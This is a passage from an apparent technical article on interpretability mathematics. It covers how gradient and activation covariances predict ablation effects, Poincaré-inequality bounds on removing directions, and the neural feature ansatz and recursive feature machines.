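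The same rescaling is possible inside a network. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) notes that multiplying all weights into a ReLU unit by a positive number c and dividing all weights out of it by c leaves the network's output unchanged. The unit's activation is multiplied by c and the slope along it is divided by c, so its diagonal entry in G is divided by c² and its entry in S is multiplied by c². A small enough c therefore puts any unit with a nonzero slope at the top of a ranking by G.

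The general rule covers mixtures of coordinates as well. Let x = Ty for an invertible matrix T, and let S′ and G′ be the two matrices in the coordinates y. Otto, Padovan and Rowley (2022), in *Model Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Balanced Truncation*, give the transformations

S = T S′ Tᵀ and G = (T⁻¹)ᵀ G′ T⁻¹.

When we multiply the two, Tᵀ cancels against its inverse, which leaves SG = T S′G′ T⁻¹. Matrices related in this way have the same eigenvalues, so the eigenvalues of SG do not depend on the choice of coordinates.

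Whitening is a change of coordinates that gives every direction variance 1. With y = S^(−1/2)(x − μ), the new activation covariance S′ is the identity, and the new gradient covariance is G′ = S^(1/2) G S^(1/2), which has the same eigenvalues as SG. Since vᵀS′v = 1 for every unit vector v, the product approximation reduces to vᵀG′v, so the eigenvalues of G′ rank its eigenvectors by predicted ablation effect as well as by slope. The predicted effect of removing several perpendicular directions together is also the sum of their individual scores. The prediction still relies on the independence assumption and still has error from curvature.

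Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, use this order of operations to look for interpretable directions in networks. They first subtract the mean of the activations, rotate to the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, drop directions with almost no variance and rescale the others to variance 1. They then compute the Jacobian to the next layer, average its outer products and rotate to the eigenvectors of the result. Finally, they drop directions with almost no influence on the next layer and scale the rest by their influence.

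### What whitened removal does to the original activation

Removing a whitened coordinate along a unit vector u usually isn't an orthogonal projection in the original space. Translated back, the operation is

x → x − (r·(x − μ)) w, where r = S^(−1/2)u and w = S^(1/2)u.

The operation is an oblique projection, which uses one vector, r, to measure the amount to remove and subtracts that amount along another, w. The two vectors point in the same direction only if u is an eigenvector of S.

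The four data points used earlier, (3, 1), (1, 3), (−3, −1) and (−1, −3), have a covariance matrix with rows (5, 3) and (3, 5). Let f(x) = x₁. Then G has one nonzero entry, and SG has one nonzero eigenvalue, 5. Up to scale, the reading vector is (1, 0) and the subtracting vector is (1, 0.6). Ordinary ablation of x₁ moves the point (3, 1) to (0, 1), while whitened removal moves it to (0, −0.8). Both set x₁ to zero, so they change the output by the same amount.

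After ordinary ablation, x₂ is still correlated with the old value of x₁, so a later layer could partly recover that value. Whitened removal subtracts 0.6x₁ from x₂, which is the part of x₂ that a linear regression on x₁ predicts, so the remainder has zero correlation with x₁. This holds in general because the entries of w = Sr are the covariances between the coordinates of x and rᵀx. Ordinary ablation suits an experimenter who wants to remove one direction and leave all perpendicular components untouched, but the score from the whitened coordinates doesn't apply directly to it.

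Otto and colleagues proved that, among all projections that keep k dimensions, the oblique projection onto the k leading whitened coordinates minimizes the squared change predicted by the trace formula. The minimum is the sum of the discarded eigenvalues of SG. Their proof also covers the case where some directions have no variance and S has no inverse. Under certain conditions on the data, the trace formula also bounds the error of the best approximation that uses only the kept coordinates, a result separate from the Taylor expansion.

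### Four combinations of slope and variance

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a small network whose hidden units each have a different combination of slope and variance. The network takes one number x, computes three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and returns 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. A fourth unit, added here, is always zero and has no connection to the output. If x has mean 0 and variance 1, the units compare as follows.

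| Unit | Value | Variance | Squared slope | Effect of mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | x | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| h₃ | x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| h₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The product of variance and squared slope gives the correct effect for every unit. S alone ranks h₁ as high as h₃, and G alone ranks h₂ above h₃.

Directions like h₁, with high variance and little slope, occur in trained networks. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues inspected the first 25 directions after the attention layer in each of five small transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113. When they chose directions by variance alone, 14 of the 125 received input from earlier layers but had no visible influence on later ones. When they used the Jacobian as well, 3 did. Guo and colleagues found a similar contrast when Gemma-2-9B, a language model, completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the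 direction that an activation-based method ranked first hardly changed the probability of "Turkish". Ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, although the change to the activation was only a quarter as long. They chose this example after seeing the overall results, so it doesn't show how common the contrast is.

Directions with low variance and a steep slope also occur in fluid dynamics. Some flows amplify small disturbances, and a simplified model that keeps only the directions of largest variance leaves those disturbances out. Otto and colleagues developed their method for such flows. *Non-Intrusive Balancing for Data-Driven Model Reduction with Oblique Projections* (2026) reports forecasting errors up to a hundred times smaller for balanced models than for models built from the directions of largest variance.

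If the variance is zero, as for h₂, mean ablation has no effect however steep the slope is, because the component already has its average value. Zero ablation still has an effect if that constant value isn't zero. For example, if a component always equals 5 and the slope is a constant 2, setting the component to zero lowers the output by 10.

The outputs at the data points don't determine the slope along such an unused direction. Guo and colleagues show that adding any linear function of the unused component to f leaves every observed output unchanged. The experimenter can still compute the gradient, because they have the network itself and can calculate its response to changes that never occur in the data.

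Steep unused directions may be rare in models trained with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues argue that this penalty shrinks weights that read from directions without variance, since those weights do nothing to improve performance on the training data. But the argument covers only directions that are unused across all the training data. A direction may vary widely over that data and still be constant on the prompts of one experiment.

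Ablating a combination of an unused direction and an ignored one can have a large effect. In the three-unit network, the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ has variance 0.5 and squared slope 2, so the predicted effect of ablating it is 1, as large as for h₃. This prediction is correct. The variation in h₁ determines how far the ablation moves the activation, and part of that movement is along h₂, to which the output is sensitive. The ablated activation is (x/2, −x/2, x), which has a value in h₂ that the network never produces on its own.

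Makelov and colleagues found a direction of this kind in the hidden units of one layer of GPT-2 Small. The model had to choose the correct one of two names to complete a sentence, and they measured how much patching reduced its preference for that name. Patching along the direction reduced the preference by 46.7 percent. Patching only the part of the direction that affects the next weight matrix's output reduced it by 13.5 percent, and patching only the part that doesn't affect that output had no effect. Replacing all the layer's hidden units increased the preference by 8 percent. The researchers concluded that patching along the direction had activated a pathway that the model does not normally use for the task.

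They also concede that the distinction is artificial in the three-unit network, because rotating the hidden layer turns the combined direction into the one that seems to carry the signal. The oblique projection from SG is the same operation in any coordinates. Here, SG has a single nonzero eigenvalue, equal to 1. The corresponding projection computes the output, 2h₂ + h₃, and subtracts that multiple of (1, 0, 1), the only direction in which the data vary. This moves every activation to (0, 0, 0), the hidden activation for x = 0, and so removes the signal without changing h₂.

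## When does a small eigenvalue guarantee that a direction can be removed?

In practice most eigenvalues of G are small but nonzero. A Taylor expansion does not bound the effect of removing a direction with a small eigenvalue, because the curvature it leaves out could be large. A Poincaré inequality gives a bound for some kinds of removal. This inequality is a property of the data distribution, and it limits the variance of any smooth function to at most a constant times the function's mean squared slope.

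### From slopes to finite changes

Suppose x is a single number, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The difference between f(a) and f(b) is the integral of the slope f′ from a to b. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of an integral is at most the length of the interval times the integral of the square, so

(f(b) − f(a))² ≤ |b − a| × ∫ f′(t)² dt, with t running from a to b.

The integral on the right is at most the mean squared slope over the whole interval. If we draw a and b independently, the average distance between them is 1/3, so the average squared difference between f(a) and f(b) is at most a third of the mean squared slope. The variance of f is half that average squared difference, so Var(f) ≤ E[f′²]/6.

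This works because the path from a to b runs through places where data occur, so the average already includes the slopes along it. A more careful argument lowers the factor from 1/6 to 1/π², about 0.101, and no smaller factor is valid for every f.

In general, a distribution satisfies a Poincaré inequality if there is a finite number C such that

Var(f) ≤ C E[‖∇f‖²]

for every differentiable f. The smallest such C is the distribution's Poincaré constant. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2018), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, collect and extend the known values for single variables. They point out that C is never smaller than the variance of x, since the function f(x) = x has slope 1 everywhere and the same variance as x. For a normal distribution the two are equal.

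| Distribution of x | Variance | Poincaré constant C |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on an interval of length 1 | 0.083 | 0.101 |
| Triangular on [−1, 1] | 0.167 | 0.173 |
| Standard normal | 1 | 1 |
| Double exponential | 2 | 4 |
| Uniform on (0, 1) and (2, 3) together | 1.083 | infinite |

Stretching a distribution by a factor k multiplies C by k², as it does the variance.

### Redrawing one component

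To get from a variance to the effect of an ablation, we split x into its component along v and the rest, meaning all the perpendicular components. We keep the rest and draw a new value for the component from its distribution given the rest. The old and new values are then independent draws from the same distribution, so the average squared change in f is twice its variance at that value of the rest. Averaging over the data gives

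mean squared change = 2 E[Var(f | rest)] ≤ 2C vᵀGv.

Here C must be a valid constant for the conditional distribution of the component given the rest, for every value of the rest. If v is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, the mean squared change in the output from redrawing the component along v is at most 2Cλ. This bound holds for changes of any size and requires no assumption about curvature.

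In the running example, f(x) = 2x₁ + 0.5x₂² with independent standard normal variables, C is 1 for each coordinate. Redrawing x₁ produces a mean squared change in f of 8, which equals the bound of 2 × 4 = 8. Redrawing x₂ produces a mean squared change of 1, below the bound of 2 × 1 = 2.

In sensitivity analysis, E[Var(f | rest)] divided by the total variance of f is called the total Sobol index of the component. If the components are independent, the index is the share of the variance of f that the component accounts for, alone or in combination with others. The mean squared change on redrawing the component is therefore 2 Var(f) times its total Sobol index. Constantine and Diaz (2015), in *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces*, use this relation to estimate the index by redrawing one component, averaging the squared change in f and dividing by twice the variance of f.

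Their method of estimating Sobol indices takes M(m + 1) runs of the model for m inputs and M samples. The diagonal entries of G are the mean squared slopes, known in this literature as derivative-based global sensitivity measures. Estimating them for all the inputs takes only M gradients, so engineers use the Poincaré inequality to avoid computing most Sobol indices. Roustant and colleagues treat an input as unimportant if C times its mean squared slope, divided by the variance of f, is below, say, 5 percent.

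Constantine and Diaz compared the measures on a seven-input formula for a piston's cycle time. The total Sobol indices were 0.60 for the piston's surface area, 0.35 for the initial gas volume, and at most 0.07 for the other inputs. Ranking the inputs by mean squared slope gave the same order, except for two temperatures whose slopes both round to zero. Ranking them by the leading eigenvector put the piston's weight above the spring coefficient, the reverse of their order by Sobol index. Constantine and Diaz warn that the measures can disagree much more for other functions, because they describe different properties.

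The bound also depends on how we write the inputs, although the Sobol index doesn't. Roustant and colleagues take f = x₁ + x₂ with independent standard normal inputs. Each input's Sobol index and Poincaré bound are both 1/2. If we replace each input by its percentile, expressed between 0 and 1, the index stays at 1/2 but the mean squared slope becomes infinite. This happens because a tiny change in percentile near 0 or 1 corresponds to a large change in the original variable.

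### Constants in many dimensions

For a normal distribution with covariance matrix S, the Poincaré constant is the largest eigenvalue of S. For a uniform distribution on a bounded convex set, it is at most the squared diameter of the set divided by π², as Pasco and Nouy (2026) note in *Gradient-based collective and structured nonlinear dimension reduction with quadratic surrogates*. If the density on such a set varies, multiplying that bound by the ratio of the highest density to the lowest gives a valid upper bound.

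These general limits can be very loose. Suppose the 4,096 coordinates of a residual stream are independent and uniform on [−1, 1]. They fill a cube of diameter 128, so the limit given by the squared diameter divided by π² is about 1,660. But we need only the constant for an interval of length 2, about 0.41, to redraw a single coordinate.

### Flat slopes on separate clusters

In the last row of the table, the data lie in two separate pieces, (0, 1) and (2, 3). A smooth function can equal 0 on the first piece and 1 on the second, rising only in the gap between them. The average includes slopes only where there is data, so it is zero, but the function's variance is 1/4. No finite C makes C times zero as large as 1/4.

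The function f(x) = tanh(5x), an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and +1, is closer to what a network computes. Suppose the data sit in two equally large, tight clusters at x = −3 and x = +3. The slope at both clusters is about 2 × 10⁻¹², so G and any first-order prediction are practically zero. Setting x to 0, the mean of the data, changes the output by 1 on every input. Redrawing x moves it to the other cluster half the time, which changes the output by 2, so the mean squared change is 0.5 × 4 = 2.

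This is a case of saturation, where the function is nearly flat locally but a larger change in its input would change its output. Saturation also occurs inside transformers. Redrawing x inserts only values that occur in the data, so the prediction can fail even when the ablation stays within the data distribution.

If the clusters' tails overlap slightly, the constant C is finite but may be too large to be useful. Roustant and colleagues quote a criterion by Muckenhoupt that gives upper and lower bounds on C from the density alone. For two normal clusters at −3 and +3, each with standard deviation 0.5, C is between roughly 3 million and 22 million. The inequality then holds for tanh(5x) only because of the rare data points near zero, where the function is steep. A sample of a million points would very probably contain none of them, so the estimated mean squared slope would be far too small.

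A direction that separates two groups of inputs, such as the sentiment direction that Tigges and colleagues found in GPT-2, could behave like this if few activations lie between the groups. Checking the distribution of the component along v takes little compute and can reveal a gap. But even if that distribution has no gap, the component's distribution given the rest of the activation may have one.

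There is also a problem in principle, because any finite dataset consists of separate points and f could do anything between them. Strictly speaking, the same is true of all the activations a language model can produce, since its input texts are discrete. Applying the theorem therefore requires assuming that a continuous distribution with a known constant describes the activations well enough, and that f doesn't change much between neighbouring data points in ways the sampled gradients miss.

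### Removing several directions

Zahm and colleagues proved a version for whole subspaces, for normally distributed inputs with covariance S. Let P be the projector onto the part of x that is kept, so that I − P extracts the part to be removed. Their theorem limits the error of the best approximation to f that uses only Px:

E[Var(f | Px)] ≤ trace(S(I − Pᵀ)G(I − P)).

The best approximation of f that uses only Px is the average of f over the data that share the same Px. Its mean squared error is half the mean squared change in f when the removed part is redrawn with Px held fixed.

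If the projection is perpendicular, the right-hand side is the trace formula from the Taylor expansion, which for a single direction is the product (vᵀSv)(vᵀGv). Here the formula gives an upper bound rather than an estimate and needs no independence assumption, but it applies to redrawing rather than mean ablation.

The error on the left depends only on which directions are removed, so we can choose whichever projector removes them and makes the right-hand side smallest. For a single direction v, this replaces the variance along v with its variance given the rest of the input, 1/(vᵀS⁻¹v). Suppose x₁ and x₂ each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The variance of x₁ given x₂ is then 0.19. For f = x₁, redrawing x₁ given x₂ changes the output by a mean square of 0.38, whereas mean ablation changes it by 1, because redrawing removes only the part of x₁ that x₂ doesn't predict. A direction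 the network depends on may therefore show a small effect under redrawing because it is redundant.

Zahm and colleagues showed that the bound is exact for linear functions, provided the projector is the one suited to S. They also showed that for the quadratic function ½xᵀAx with standard normal inputs, the directions that minimise the bound also minimise the true error, and the bound is then twice the error. The coordinate x₂ in the running example is one such case, with a bound of 1 on a conditional variance of 0.5.

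The third kind is a sum of sine waves, one for each coordinate, with amplitudes aᵢ and frequencies ωᵢ. Discarding a coordinate causes an error of ½aᵢ²(1 − exp(−2ωᵢ²)), while its contribution to the bound is ½aᵢ²ωᵢ²(1 + exp(−2ωᵢ²)). The bound contains an extra factor of ωᵢ² because a high-frequency wave can be steep even when its amplitude is small. If all frequencies are equal, the bound still ranks the coordinates correctly, but it grows without limit as the frequency rises, while the error stays bounded.

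When a function oscillates at different frequencies along different directions, ranking the directions by eigenvalue can fail, because a small but rapid oscillation can have a large mean squared slope. For example, let f(x) = 0.1 sin(100x), with x standard normal. The slope is 10 cos(100x), so the mean squared slope is about 50. But f stays between −0.1 and 0.1, and redrawing x changes it by a mean square of about 0.01. The Poincaré bound on this change is 2 × 50 = 100, which is valid but about ten thousand times larger than the actual value.

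Now add a slow wave in a second coordinate:

f(x) = sin(x₁) + 0.1 sin(100x₂).

The diagonal entries of G are about 0.57 for x₁ and 50 for x₂, but redrawing x₁ changes the output by a mean square of 0.86, and redrawing x₂ by 0.01. Someone who keeps only the coordinate with the larger entry will therefore keep the wrong one. Zahm and colleagues describe a family of such functions, with each frequency equal to 1 divided by the squared amplitude, for which minimising the bound selects the worst possible set of coordinates.

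If C is moderate and the eigenvalue is small, the inequality therefore shows that redrawing the component has little effect. The effect may also be small when the eigenvalue is large, because the inequality gives only an upper bound.

### When no single constant works

The guarantee requires the distribution of the removed part given the kept part to satisfy a Poincaré inequality, with a constant that stays bounded as the kept part varies. A Poincaré inequality for the data distribution as a whole isn't enough. Teixeira Parente, Wallin and Wohlmuth (2020), in *Generalized bounds for active subspaces*, point out that the original theorem on active subspaces relied on the unstated assumption that one constant holds for every value of the kept part.

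Their counterexample has two independent inputs, each exponentially distributed with mean 1, which jointly satisfy a Poincaré inequality with C = 4. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees gives y = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, which is kept, and z = (x₂ − x₁)/√2, which is removed. Because both inputs are positive, z lies between −y and y, and given y it is uniform on that interval. The interval has length 2y, so the Poincaré constant for z given y is 4y²/π². Since y can be arbitrarily large, no single constant works for every value of y.

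They prove a weaker guarantee for cases where the gradient's squared length never exceeds some number L. The error is then at most a constant times S^(1/(1 + ε)), where S is the sum of the discarded eigenvalues and the user chooses ε > 0. A smaller ε brings the power closer to 1 but may make the constant very large. For the rotated example with ε = 1 and L = 1, the constant is about 2.2. An eigenvalue of 0.0001 then guarantees an error of at most about 0.022, whereas an ordinary inequality with C = 1 would guarantee at most 0.0001. Eigenvalues must therefore be much smaller under the weaker guarantee to ensure the same error.

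Weighted Poincaré inequalities are another remedy. They multiply the squared slope at each point by a weight w(x) before averaging, so that slopes count for more in some places than in others. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, the weight w(x) = x gives

Var(f) ≤ E[x f′(x)²].

For f(x) = x this is exact because both sides equal 1, while the ordinary inequality with C = 4 gives a bound of 4. In *On One Dimensional Weighted Poincaré Inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis*, Heredia, Joulin and Roustant (2024) construct weights that make the inequality exact for a chosen increasing or decreasing function. They also estimate suitable weights from data. In a model of river flooding, their weighted bounds on the total Sobol indices were clearly closer to the true values than the unweighted bounds. Weighted inequalities also exist for some heavy-tailed distributions, which produce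 extreme values too often to satisfy an ordinary inequality.

These results treat one input at a time and assume that the inputs are independent. *On Weighted Poincaré Inequalities for Multivariate Liouville Distributions* (Heredia, 2026) extends them to groups of dependent inputs, provided that the groups are independent and the dependence within each group has one of several known forms. Network activations have no known distribution of this kind, so an experimenter would first have to fit one. Weights also can't help when clusters are completely separate, because multiplying a zero slope by any weight still gives zero.

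### Nonlinear features

A function can depend on a single nonlinear feature of its input and still have no removable direction. For example, if x is standard normal and f depends only on the squared length of x, then G has the same eigenvalue in every direction.

Nouy and Pasco (2025), in *Surrogate to Poincaré inequalities on manifolds for dimension reduction*, study approximations that keep such features g(x). Redrawing means moving x along a surface on which g is constant, such as a sphere. Only the part of the gradient of f along this surface affects the error, and a Poincaré constant for the surface converts the mean square of that part into an upper bound on the error. For data distributed uniformly on the unit sphere in d dimensions, that constant is 1/(d − 1).

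The difficulty with clusters also arises here, even if the data have no gaps. Let x be a single standard normal variable, let f(x) = x, and keep the feature g(x) = x². Knowing x² leaves two possible points, x and −x. There is no surface connecting them to move along, so the mean squared slope along it is zero, yet x² contains no information about the sign of x and the error is 1. Nouy and Pasco call it a "truly challenging task" just to ensure that the constant is finite for nonlinear features. Other researchers use features built from smooth, invertible maps, which help keep the surfaces connected, but Pasco and Nouy note that this doesn't bound the constant.

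Their own work makes features easier to find but does not strengthen the guarantee. They replace the loss, which is hard to minimise, with a quadratic one that they minimise by solving an eigenvector problem. In a test on a family of functions that three features could represent exactly, the new method always reached a loss of zero on the training data, while direct minimisation mostly failed with 150 training points or fewer. With only two features, the methods performed about equally well.

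### Which ablations do the theorems cover?

The theorems cover resampling a component from its distribution conditional on everything that is kept. Researchers mostly use other kinds of ablation on networks.

Mean and zero ablation insert a fixed value. Write f_c for the output after the ablation. Since f_c depends only on the rest of x, the mean squared change splits exactly into two terms:

E[(f − f_c)²] = E[Var(f | rest)] + E[(E[f | rest] − f_c)²].

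The Poincaré inequality bounds the first term. The second term is the squared distance between the ablated output and the average output over data with the same rest, and it depends on how f behaves at the inserted value. For x₂ in the running example, the terms are 0.5 and 0.25, which add up to the 0.75 found earlier for mean ablation. Inserting a fixed value therefore always produces at least half the mean squared change of redrawing, so a small effect under mean ablation implies a small effect under redrawing, but the reverse doesn't hold.

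The second term can be large even for normally distributed data with C = 1. Let x have 1,000 independent standard normal coordinates. Nearly all points have a length close to 31.6, so they are far from the mean, which is the origin. Let f(x) be 1 − ‖x‖/10 within a distance of 10 from the origin and 0 elsewhere. On any realistic sample, f and its gradient are zero, and redrawing all 1,000 coordinates leaves the output at 0. But setting them all to their means changes the output to 1. Zero ablation does the same thing here because the means are zero. When the mean isn't zero, zero ablation can move the activation even farther from the data than mean ablation does.

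Zahm and colleagues give an upper bound for mean ablation, but it uses the steepest slope instead of the average one. If the slope of f never exceeds L, the mean squared change is at most L² times the total variance of the removed components. In the last example, L is 0.1 and the total variance is 1,000, so the bound is 10, while the true value is 1. L must also bound the slope between the data and the inserted value, so it can't be computed from G.

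Resample ablation replaces a component with its value from another input, chosen without regard to the rest of the current activation. This is equivalent to redrawing the component given the rest only if the two are independent. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are jointly normal with variance 1 and correlation 0.995, so that they rarely differ by more than 0.3, and let f = max(|x₁ − x₂| − 1, 0). On the data, f and its slopes are almost always zero, and f almost always stays at zero when x₁ is redrawn given x₂. Taking x₁ from another input makes the two coordinates independent, and the mean squared change in f is then about 0.56.

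For normally distributed data, whitening solves this problem. The whitened coordinates are independent, so exchanging one for its value on another input is the same as redrawing it, and the trace bound applies. But whitening removes only correlation, so if the activations aren't normally distributed, the whitened coordinates can still depend on one another, and an exchange can produce combinations that never occur in the network.

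## Do the leading directions show what a network has learned?

The eigenvectors of G describe the function a network computes, and their definition doesn't involve training. But if training strengthens the weights along the directions that affect the output most, the leading eigenvectors also show which features the network has learned. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that this happens in every layer. Their proposal is called the neural feature ansatz. An ansatz is a form that researchers assume because it seems to fit.

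### The neural feature ansatz

Let h be the activation that enters a layer with weight matrix W, so that the layer computes Wh and then applies its nonlinearity. The squared length of Wv is vᵀWᵀWv, so the leading eigenvectors of WᵀW are the directions of h that the layer amplifies most. The ansatz says that after training

WᵀW ∝ G^α,

where G is the gradient covariance at h and α is a positive power. Raising G to a power keeps its eigenvectors and raises each eigenvalue to that power. The original statement has α = 1, and later versions allow other values.

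WᵀW and G must agree to some extent. By the chain rule, the gradient at h is Wᵀ times the gradient at Wh, so G = WᵀKW, where K is the gradient covariance at Wh. Any direction that W maps to zero therefore has zero sensitivity. However, K depends on the later layers and could change how the remaining directions rank by sensitivity. If K is a multiple of the identity, the ansatz holds with α = 1. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved a version of this for normally distributed inputs and infinitely wide later layers with random weights. They also proved the ansatz for a layer that starts at zero and trains on a single example x. Each training step then adds a multiple of x to every row of W, so WᵀW and G are both multiples of xxᵀ. Neither case resembles ordinary training, so the evidence for the ansatz is mainly empirical.

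In four tasks on photographs of faces, the correlation between the entries of the two matrices ranged from 0.970 to 0.998 in the first layer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 classification tasks with tabular data, and found median correlations above 0.85. For these tasks they started the first layer near zero and subtracted the initial weights before comparing, so the result applies to the change in the weights during training, which can differ from the final weights.

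One experiment used G to choose which pixels to replace in the test images of a network that detected lipstick with 90.79 percent accuracy. The largest diagonal entries of G were around the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test image with those of one person lowered accuracy by only 3.66 percent, while replacing the eye pixels marked by G lowered it by 27.22 percent. G thus revealed a dependence on the eyes that a person would not have guessed. The comparison doesn't show whether G picks pixels better than other methods would, because the lip region was chosen by hand.

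### Recursive feature machines

If G captures the features that networks learn, a model without layers should be able to learn them from G too. Kernel regression is such a model. It predicts the output at a new point from a weighted sum of the point's similarities to the training examples, and similarity falls with distance. Ordinary distance treats all directions alike, so differences along irrelevant directions affect similarity as much as differences along relevant ones.

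Radhakrishnan and colleagues adapted the distance using a method they call a recursive feature machine. It measures the squared distance between x and z as (x − z)ᵀM(x − z), starting with M equal to the identity. It fits the regression, computes G for the fitted function, replaces M with G, and repeats. Trivedi and colleagues had earlier rescaled data by an estimate of G, but only once. On the 121 tabular tasks, the recursive feature machine had an average accuracy of 85.37 percent, compared with 83.76 percent for the same kernel without reweighting and 79.37 percent for neural networks.

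Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, applied the method to arithmetic modulo 61, in which 60 + 3 equals 2. Each input has 122 coordinates, split into two blocks of 61. A 1 in the first block marks the first number, and a 1 in the second block marks the second number. Neural networks trained on such problems show grokking, a sudden rise in test accuracy long after training accuracy has reached 100 percent. The recursive feature machine behaved in the same way, with zero training error at every iteration and test accuracy that stayed near zero for about eight iterations before jumping to 100 percent.

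G changed gradually during those eight iterations. The part of it that relates the first number to the second became circulant, meaning that each row was a copy of the row above, shifted by one place. Neural networks that solved the same problems had the same pattern in WᵀW, which was highly correlated with their own G.

The leading eigenvectors alone would poorly summarize what these models learned. Mallinar and colleagues point out that the learned matrix isn't low-rank, so keeping only a few directions would discard part of the solution. They also found that standard kernel machines learn the task easily once the inputs are transformed by a random circulant matrix, in which each row is a shifted copy of the row above. The shifted-row pattern is therefore what matters, and two successful models may have different eigenvectors.

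Reweighting by G does not reproduce everything networks do. In *K-Inverse-RFM*, Pasternak (2025) found that recursive feature machines perform much worse than neural networks on modular arithmetic when some training labels are wrong, some inputs are over-represented, or the numbers are encoded in a more complex way. Transforming the training labels closed some or all of the gap, depending on the task.

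### Where the ansatz holds exactly, and where it fails

Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, showed that the power α depends on depth. They studied linear networks, which multiply the input by one weight matrix after another with no nonlinearity in between. With two layers the Jacobian is W₂W₁, so

G = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁.

If the layers are balanced, meaning W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ, then G = (W₁ᵀW₁)² and the ansatz holds exactly with α = 1/2. Substituting the same condition through L layers gives α = 1/L. Layers that start balanced stay balanced if the training steps are small enough, and weight decay gradually balances layers that start unbalanced.

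In one five-layer network that started unbalanced, the cosine similarity between W₁ᵀW₁ and G^(1/5) rose from 0.915 before training to 1.000 after. Because it started so high, we can't infer much from a high similarity after training without knowing the starting value.

With ReLU units, the ansatz can fail even for a network that fits its target perfectly. Tansley and colleagues take

f(x) = max(x₁, 0) + max(x₂, 0),

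with inputs spread evenly over a square centred on the origin. A network with two hidden units computes this by reading x₁ with one unit and x₂ with the other, so WᵀW is the identity and has no preferred direction. The slope along each coordinate is 1 on half of the inputs and 0 on the rest, and both slopes are 1 on a quarter of the inputs. G therefore has the rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.5). Its leading eigenvector lies along (1, 1), with an eigenvalue of 0.75, and the other eigenvalue is 0.25. No power of this matrix is proportional to the identity. G correctly reports that raising both coordinates together has more effect than raising one and lowering the other, but neither hidden unit reads the sum x₁ + x₂.

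The ansatz can also hold for an irrelevant reason. If we add a third unit that takes x₁ + x₂ as input but has an output weight of zero, the unit has no effect on the network's output. However, WᵀW now has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), which makes it exactly four times G.

A function can also have the correct G and fit poorly, or fit closely and have the wrong G. Adding a constant to a function that fits well leaves G unchanged, however much it worsens the fit. If the target contains a small, fast ripple like the sine wave in the previous section, a function that leaves out the ripple can fit closely and still have a G very different from the target's.

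### An exact condition at the end of training

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replaced the ansatz with a formula they could prove. Weight decay adds ½λ‖W‖² to the training loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If training converges, the gradient of this total with respect to W is zero, so

λW + E[q hᵀ] = 0,

where q is the gradient of the loss ℓ with respect to Wh and E averages over the training examples. Multiplying from the left by Wᵀ turns q into ∇ℓ, the gradient of the loss with respect to h. This gives

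WᵀW = −(1/λ) E[∇ℓ hᵀ].

Unlike G, the right-hand side uses gradients of the loss instead of the output, and it includes the activations themselves.

To first order, zero-ablating v at the layer's input changes the loss on one example by −(v·h)(v·∇ℓ). By the formula, this change averages λ‖Wv‖² over the training data at the end of training. The directions the layer amplifies most are therefore the ones whose removal is predicted to increase the loss most.

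That prediction can be far too small. Suppose a single weight w is trained to fit y = 2x, where x has mean 0 and variance 1, the loss is half the squared error and λ is 0.1. Training ends at w ≈ 1.82, and the formula predicts that removing x raises the loss by 0.33, but the true increase is 1.98. Training ends close to the minimum of the loss, where the slope is small, so a prediction based on the slope is also small, even though x is the only useful input.

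In networks trained on two standard image sets, the two sides of the theorem were generally more correlated than the two sides of the ansatz. Boix-Adsera and colleagues also explain why the ansatz usually works. For one family of kernels, they wrote G and a closely related form of their matrix as sums over pairs of training examples. The sums differ only in the weight given to each pair, and in modular arithmetic the two sets of weights were almost proportional. When they replaced G with their matrix in recursive feature machines, average accuracy on 120 tabular tasks was 85.22 percent, compared with 85.10 percent for G.

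They also constructed a case where the two differ. The target is 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and all but one in 100,000 inputs are the point (1, 1, 0, 0). The gradient there is (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0), so almost all of G lies in the first two coordinates. But the network must also fit the rare inputs where x₃x₄ isn't zero, and that term needs much larger weights. After training, the cosine similarity with WᵀW was 0.994 for the new formula and below 0.068 for G. Because G is an average over the data, it can miss what the network has learned for rare inputs.

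The theorem requires weight decay and applies only to networks that have converged. In the image experiments, the correlation was low for most of training and rose sharply only near the end. The condition also holds at every critical point, so it can't explain why training reaches one solution rather than another.

### Recovering the directions that a target depends on

A different test is whether G finds the right directions when we know what they are. Multi-index models provide such cases. In these models the target depends on x only through a few projections,

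f*(x) = g(Ux),

where U has r rows and r is much smaller than the number of coordinates d. A target that depends only on x₁ + x₂ and x₃, for example, has r = 2 even if x has a thousand coordinates. By the earlier argument about zero eigenvalues, if we know f*, the eigenvectors of G with nonzero eigenvalues span the relevant subspace, provided that g varies in every direction.

In practice we have only examples of f*, so we must compute G from a function fitted to them. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (Zhu, Davis and colleagues, 2026) proves that we can still recover the relevant directions from this G even when the fitted function predicts poorly. With roughly d^(p+δ) examples, where δ is between 0 and 1, kernel regression learns the part of a polynomial target of degree up to p and misses the rest. If the learned part varies along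 all r relevant directions, the first r eigenvectors of G converge to the relevant subspace as d grows.

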